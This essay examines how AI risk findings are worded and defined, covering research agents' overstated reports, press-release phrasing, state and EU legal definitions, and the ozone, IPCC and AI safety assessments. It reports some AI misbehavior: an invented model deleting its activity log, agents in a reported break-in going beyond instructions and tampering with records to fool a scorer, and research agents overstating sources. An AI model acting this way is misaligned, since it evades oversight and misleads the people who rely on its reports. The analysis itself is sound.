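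AI research agents, which search many documents and write a report, can also overstate what their sources say. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested whether such reports' conclusions were stronger than the sources they cited. One AI system looked for evidence supporting each conclusion, another for evidence against it, and a third scored the result. By this measure, 85 to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's conclusions were materially overstated, depending on the set of questions, compared with 45 to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 25 to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

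Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to compare parts of the same articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the main claim tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section, so an agent that reads only abstracts has a worse starting point than one that also reads the discussion.

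### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose that researchers test an AI model called Heron 3 (an invented example) in a simulated office. They run it 400 times and give it conflicting instructions in a randomly chosen half of the runs. It deletes its activity log in 24 of the 200 runs with the conflict and in 2 of the 200 without. A press officer writes:

> AI systems hide their actions from the people who supervise them.

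This is about all AI systems, in the present tense, with no setting, and "hide" adds a motive. A version that follows the findings above would be:

> In a simulated office, conflicting instructions caused the AI model Heron 3 to delete its activity log in 24 of 200 runs, compared with 2 of 200 without the conflict. The test does not show how often this happens in real use.

"Caused" is justified because the researchers assigned the conflict at random. Weak wording can be inaccurate, and "may be linked to" would have understated this result. The blackmail study also had a control condition, so a careful headline writer could have called the conflict over goals a cause there too.

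The sentence is too long for a headline, but "Conflicting instructions made one AI model delete its log in tests" keeps the main conditions. If the researchers also expect the next version of Heron to behave the same way in this test, they should give the probability in numbers as well as words, as in "very likely (more than 90%)".

### From health and climate to AI

The findings about AI summaries apply most directly here, since some of the claims that Singha Roy and colleagues scored were about AI research. The advice to print numbers beside probability words probably applies too. It worked for both climate and intelligence reports, and there is no obvious reason people would read "very likely" differently in a sentence about AI.

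It is less clear that the numbers would be accurate. Readers can learn from a fixed scale what an expert believes, but not whether the expert is right. The *Reactor Safety Study* gave numerical error ranges, and they were too narrow. Forecasts about machines that nobody has built yet have even less of a record to check them against.

Applying the press release results to AI requires more caution. Journalists who cover AI probably also follow the wording they receive, but the health studies compared university releases with peer-reviewed papers. An AI company often announces a result in its own report or blog post, so there may be no separate paper to compare the announcement with, and the company may be selling the product it describes. Nobody has run a trial like the one by Adams and colleagues on AI companies' announcements.

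The typical error also differs, because health news tends to treat a correlation as a cause, whereas AI research often treats one model in one setting as if it were AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluation papers do this. The 2014 study's method would count a press release that matched such an abstract as accurate, even though the release would mislead readers. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" have also become rarer in machine-learning abstracts. *SciZoom* (2026) found a 22.8% drop after language models came into use, though this doesn't prove that the models caused it.

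None of these studies measured whether better wording led a minister or legislator to make a better decision. The experiments on probability words also tested only people who read the original text, and not whether headline writers keep a number given in brackets.

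## Fixed definitions and expert assessments

Careful wording improves one press release or headline at a time. Institutions can also act earlier by publishing a definition that anyone can check, reviewing the evidence at regular intervals, or having governments approve each sentence of a summary. AI policymakers have begun to copy the definitions and reviews, but not the government approval of summaries.

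### The definition of cloud computing

"Cloud computing" became a selling point around 2008. In September of that year Larry Ellison, then head of the software company Oracle, told financial analysts that the industry had redefined the term to include "everything that we already do". Buyers who wanted the savings advertised for cloud services could not tell from the label whether a product would deliver them.

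The US National Institute of Standards and Technology worked on a definition for years and went through 15 drafts before it published the final one in 2011, according to NIST. In the seven-page document, Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, list five characteristics:

- Customers can get more computing power by themselves, without dealing with the provider's staff.
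- They can reach the service over a network from ordinary devices such as phones and laptops.
- The provider's machines serve many customers and switch between them as demand changes.
- Capacity can grow and shrink quickly.
- The provider measures how much each customer uses.

The definition also lists three things a customer can rent (finished software, a platform for running the customer's own programs, or basic computing power and storage) and four ways of sharing the machines, from private to public.

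Suppose a firm rents out a server for a fixed monthly fee, and a customer who wants a second one has to phone a salesman and wait a week. That service doesn't meet the definition's requirements for self-service and quick growth, and a buyer can see this without any expertise. Unlike the definition of nanotechnology by size, this definition names the properties that people were paying for.

Mell and Grance wrote their definition of cloud computing for federal agencies, and its use was optional for everyone else. The US government's security approval program for cloud services adopted it. A 2014 international standard kept all five of its characteristics and added a sixth, that customers who share machines cannot see each other's data.

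Wide adoption does not prove that vendors became more honest, and no study seems to have compared their advertising before and after the definition. In 2018 NIST published further guidance on how to decide whether a service qualifies, so agencies evidently still needed help seven years later. Some of the wording is also open to dispute. For example, capacity has to grow automatically only "in some cases". The definition is probably most useful in contracts, where a buyer can demand the five characteristics and refuse to pay without them.

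### "Catastrophic risk" in three American states

Legislators have done something similar for AI. California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

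- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Researchers often use "catastrophic risk" to mean something far larger than SB 53 does. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that an event with ten million deaths would count as a global catastrophe and one with ten thousand would not. A state has good reason to act on much smaller disasters, and SB 53 states its threshold openly. But someone who reads that a company has reported a "catastrophic risk" to California may imagine a threat to civilization, when the company could mean an accident on the scale of a plane crash.

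The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates across several incidents. If a model contributed to ten separate incidents that each seriously injured 40 people, 400 people would be hurt and none of the incidents would reach the threshold.

Even careful summaries leave out part of this definition. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens by describing catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A table in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, has "50+ deaths". Both omit serious injuries, so a reader would wrongly conclude that an attack that seriously injured 60 people but killed nobody was too small to count. The committee does print the full definition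 on the next page.

New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a different term, "critical harm", and a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment on the New York State Senate website uses California's definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition in Illinois's SB 315 "virtually identical" to California's and New York's.

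Developers, journalists and officials in the three states can therefore use "catastrophic risk" in the same sense, which is not true of "alignment". But any mistake in California's wording is now in all three laws.

### Loss of control and deception

The European Union has its own definitions in a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The glossary in the European Commission's official text (2025) defines deception. An appendix describes loss of control, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it.

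| Term | Key words | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, three states | "causing death or bodily injury" | A real event that officials can investigate | Any definition of control, and every case in which nobody is hurt |
| Loss of control, EU | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | The researchers' concern, including before any harm occurs | How much control people must lose |
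| Deception, three states | "deceptive techniques" used to "subvert the controls or monitoring" | The difference between a staged test and other use | A definition of "deceptive" |
| Deception, EU | "systematically produce false beliefs in others" | Behavior that people can observe, without guessing at motives | The difference between deceiving someone and being wrong |

For Illinois, the wording comes from the version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

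The EU's definition of deception does not read human motives into a model's text, a fault that critics found in research on scheming. But the definition is too broad. It covers a chatbot that always gives the wrong date for a battle, because the chatbot systematically produces false beliefs, though few researchers would call that deception. The code is better on misalignment because it lists "misalignment with human intent" separately from "misalignment with human values", two ideas that companies often treat as one.

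Whether the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 counts as a loss-of-control incident depends on the definition. OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their instructions, so the company had arguably lost the ability to direct them reliably, which would fit the EU's description. In California, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, and there is no report that the break-in did.

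OpenAI's agents also tampered with records of what they had done, which looks more like the deception California's legislators had in mind. SB 53 exempts behavior in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but the exemption probably would not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the agents did not demonstrate such a risk because they were trying to fool an automatic scorer. A regulator could reply that they did, because such agents could hide a real cyberattack.

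The exemption itself is sensible because it takes into account whether researchers had set out to produce the behavior, which many headlines about misbehaving AI left out.

The injury requirement is harder to defend on technical grounds. In a report for policymakers, Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research treats loss of control as a matter of degree (Pistillo 2025). A company could also lose control of a model for weeks before anyone was hurt. The requirement may have come from bargaining. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed several definitions "to address opposition concerns" and limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

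The EU's code also requires developers to show that their tests have "external validity", for example by documenting how the test differs from real use. This would have helped with the blackmail experiment, where most of the confusion came from readers who did not know the setting. But the full documentation goes to regulators. The public gets a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and only if the developer needs to publish one to manage the risk, so journalists may still not learn the test conditions.

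### When a fixed definition goes out of date

A fixed definition can become wrong as technology changes. Under the AI Act, officials presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. When the act passed, this covered a handful of models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that it might cover hundreds of models within a few years, although they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies at the frontier. The category would then include fairly ordinary models as well as the most advanced ones, simply because computing had become cheaper.

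They asked the European Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, and to allow emergency changes in rare cases. California's threshold is ten times higher, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update it. But this review covers only the definitions of frontier models and the companies that make them. Nobody has to check whether the definition of "catastrophic risk" still matches the science, or to define "loss of control". An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change which developers it covered, but under the final version only the legislature can do so.

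New York and Illinois were more flexible, since their officials may recommend changes to any part of the law in annual reports. The first reports are due in 2028 and 2029. Until then, developers will apply definitions that California wrote before the incidents of July 2026.

### The ozone assessments

Governments have had more practice with standing assessments, in which experts review the evidence every few years. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. For the next ten years governments relied mostly on separate national reviews, whose estimates kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 16% in 1979 and at 2 to 4% in 1984. Supporters of a ban and CFC manufacturers could each cite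 a review that favored their side.

About 150 scientists from several countries then wrote an assessment, which the World Meteorological Organization, NASA and other bodies published in 1986. The scientists projected that if CFC emissions continued at the 1980 rate, the world would lose about 9% of its ozone by the second half of the 21st century. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to review the treaty's limits at least every four years in light of current science. After the first review, in 1990, they decided to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

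Scholars disagree about how much the assessments contributed. Edward Parson, in his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), argues that authoritative assessments mattered more than individual research results, because they limited what negotiators could plausibly claim. The political scientist Karen Litfin is more skeptical. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), she argues that negotiators interpreted the same findings according to their interests. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 also made the danger seem urgent, although nobody could yet explain the hole and negotiators had formally excluded it from the talks.

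The record fits a modest version of Parson's view. After 1986, governments argued less about whether CFCs were a threat, but they still disagreed about policy. The United States wanted to eliminate almost all CFCs, while the European Community at first wanted little more than a limit on production.

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, provides the best evidence that an assessment can change the position of someone who profits from doubt. On March 4, 1988, its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. DuPont announced later that month that it would stop making them. But the treaty had already begun to shrink the market for CFCs, and DuPont was developing substitutes to sell, so it had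 much less money to lose by agreeing with the scientists.

Politicians with nothing to lose could still ignore the assessments. In September 1995, a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether CFCs really damaged the ozone layer. Several assessments had already been published, and Molina and Rowland would win the Nobel Prize for their ozone research three weeks later. At the hearing, John Doolittle, a California Republican who wanted to delay the American ban on CFCs, dismissed a request for peer-reviewed evidence as "mumbo-jumbo".

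### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent for AI began at a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The resulting *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) appeared six months later. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026.

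More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations, including China and the EU, reviewed a draft, as did companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The nominees could give "technical feedback only", and the writers kept "full discretion" over the content. Governments and companies therefore could not delete sentences they disliked, and reviewing the draft did not mean agreeing to any of it. The report makes no policy recommendations.

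The interim report's foreword promised to show where experts disagree as well as where they agree. The 2026 team includes people with very different expectations. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, for example, thinks institutions will slow AI's effects on society, while Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought studies how AI could rapidly speed up its own development. The executive summary says that AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically. This is fair to all sides, but it gives no odds, so a politician can quote whichever possibility suits a speech. Sherman Kent had the same complaint about the phrase "serious possibility" in 1951.

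Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had included. They announced this change openly, and it partly reverses the widening of "safety". They left the broader concerns to a new United Nations scientific panel, which published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already cites the two reports side by side. The UN panel assesses risks too, so if the two bodies ever contradict each other, people will be able to choose the answer they prefer, as they did with the national ozone reviews.

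AI changes much faster than the stratosphere. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December agents often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The team has tried to keep up by publishing shorter updates between editions, including one on capabilities in October 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*) and another on safeguards a month later (Bengio and colleagues).

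The report is much weaker politically than the ozone assessments. The ozone assessments informed a treaty whose members had promised to reconsider its limits, whereas no government has to act when a new edition of the AI report comes out. The United States supported the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one, and it is not listed among the countries with nominees on the 2026 panel. Bengio's signature on the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence gives opponents another reason to discount the report. The writers' independence partly answers this objection, but Bengio has final responsibility for the text.

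### Approval line by line

The IPCC gives governments far more power over its summaries. Scientists write the chapters of a report and draft a summary for policymakers, and governments send written comments. Delegates from the panel's 195 member countries then meet the authors for about a week. They go through the summary one sentence at a time, and a sentence passes only when nobody objects. Delegates may ask for different wording, but the authors can refuse a change that conflicts with the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without editing them.

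This prevents the main failure of the 1975 reactor study, a summary that overstated the report's findings, because authors have to show people looking for weaknesses that the chapters support every sentence. It is also awkward for a government to call a finding unfounded after its own delegates accepted it.

Critics say that governments use the meeting to weaken the text. In Madrid in 1995, scientists wanted to report an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. After long resistance from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, delegates settled on "discernible", which means that the influence is detectable but not necessarily large. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income, because the charts might have affected negotiations over who should make cuts. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped write the section on international cooperation,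 complained that the process had gained political credibility "by sacrificing scientific integrity". The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach and colleagues, compared drafts with approved versions. Recent summaries had usually grown during government review and approval, by 17 to 53%, but politically sensitive passages shrank when delegates could not agree on them. In the one summary the researchers followed through every stage, its authors had made most of the changes before the approval meeting began. Several of the researchers had worked for the IPCC, and a longer text can still be weaker, but the study suggests that governments more often add qualifications and examples than delete findings. They seem to weaken summaries most where a finding would affect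 their own obligations.

Approval only weakly commits governments to a report's findings. In October 2018 the United States let the summary of the 1.5°C report pass, but declared that this did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report, and offered only to "note" it. The approval procedure also does not control press coverage. Governments had approved every sentence of the summary, but headlines about a twelve-year deadline still appeared within a day.

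For AI, line-by-line approval would probably do more harm than good at present. It would give a veto to governments that are competing to build the technology, and a text that took months to negotiate would be out of date when published. The 2026 executive order might also require American delegates to object to "AI" in the title.

### Penalties for misleading statements

The three state laws can punish a company that misrepresents a risk, whereas an assessment can only embarrass it. The laws prohibit developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. A company could face a civil penalty if it told customers that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon when its own tests suggested otherwise.

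The prohibition is narrow. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, which would protect most people who repeat a finding without its conditions. Selling a chatbot as "aligned" would probably not break it, because "aligned" is not a clear claim about catastrophic risk. California's legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where the law treats a developer as large. The prohibition applies only to developers, so it does not restrict how a senator or a newspaper describes the same model.
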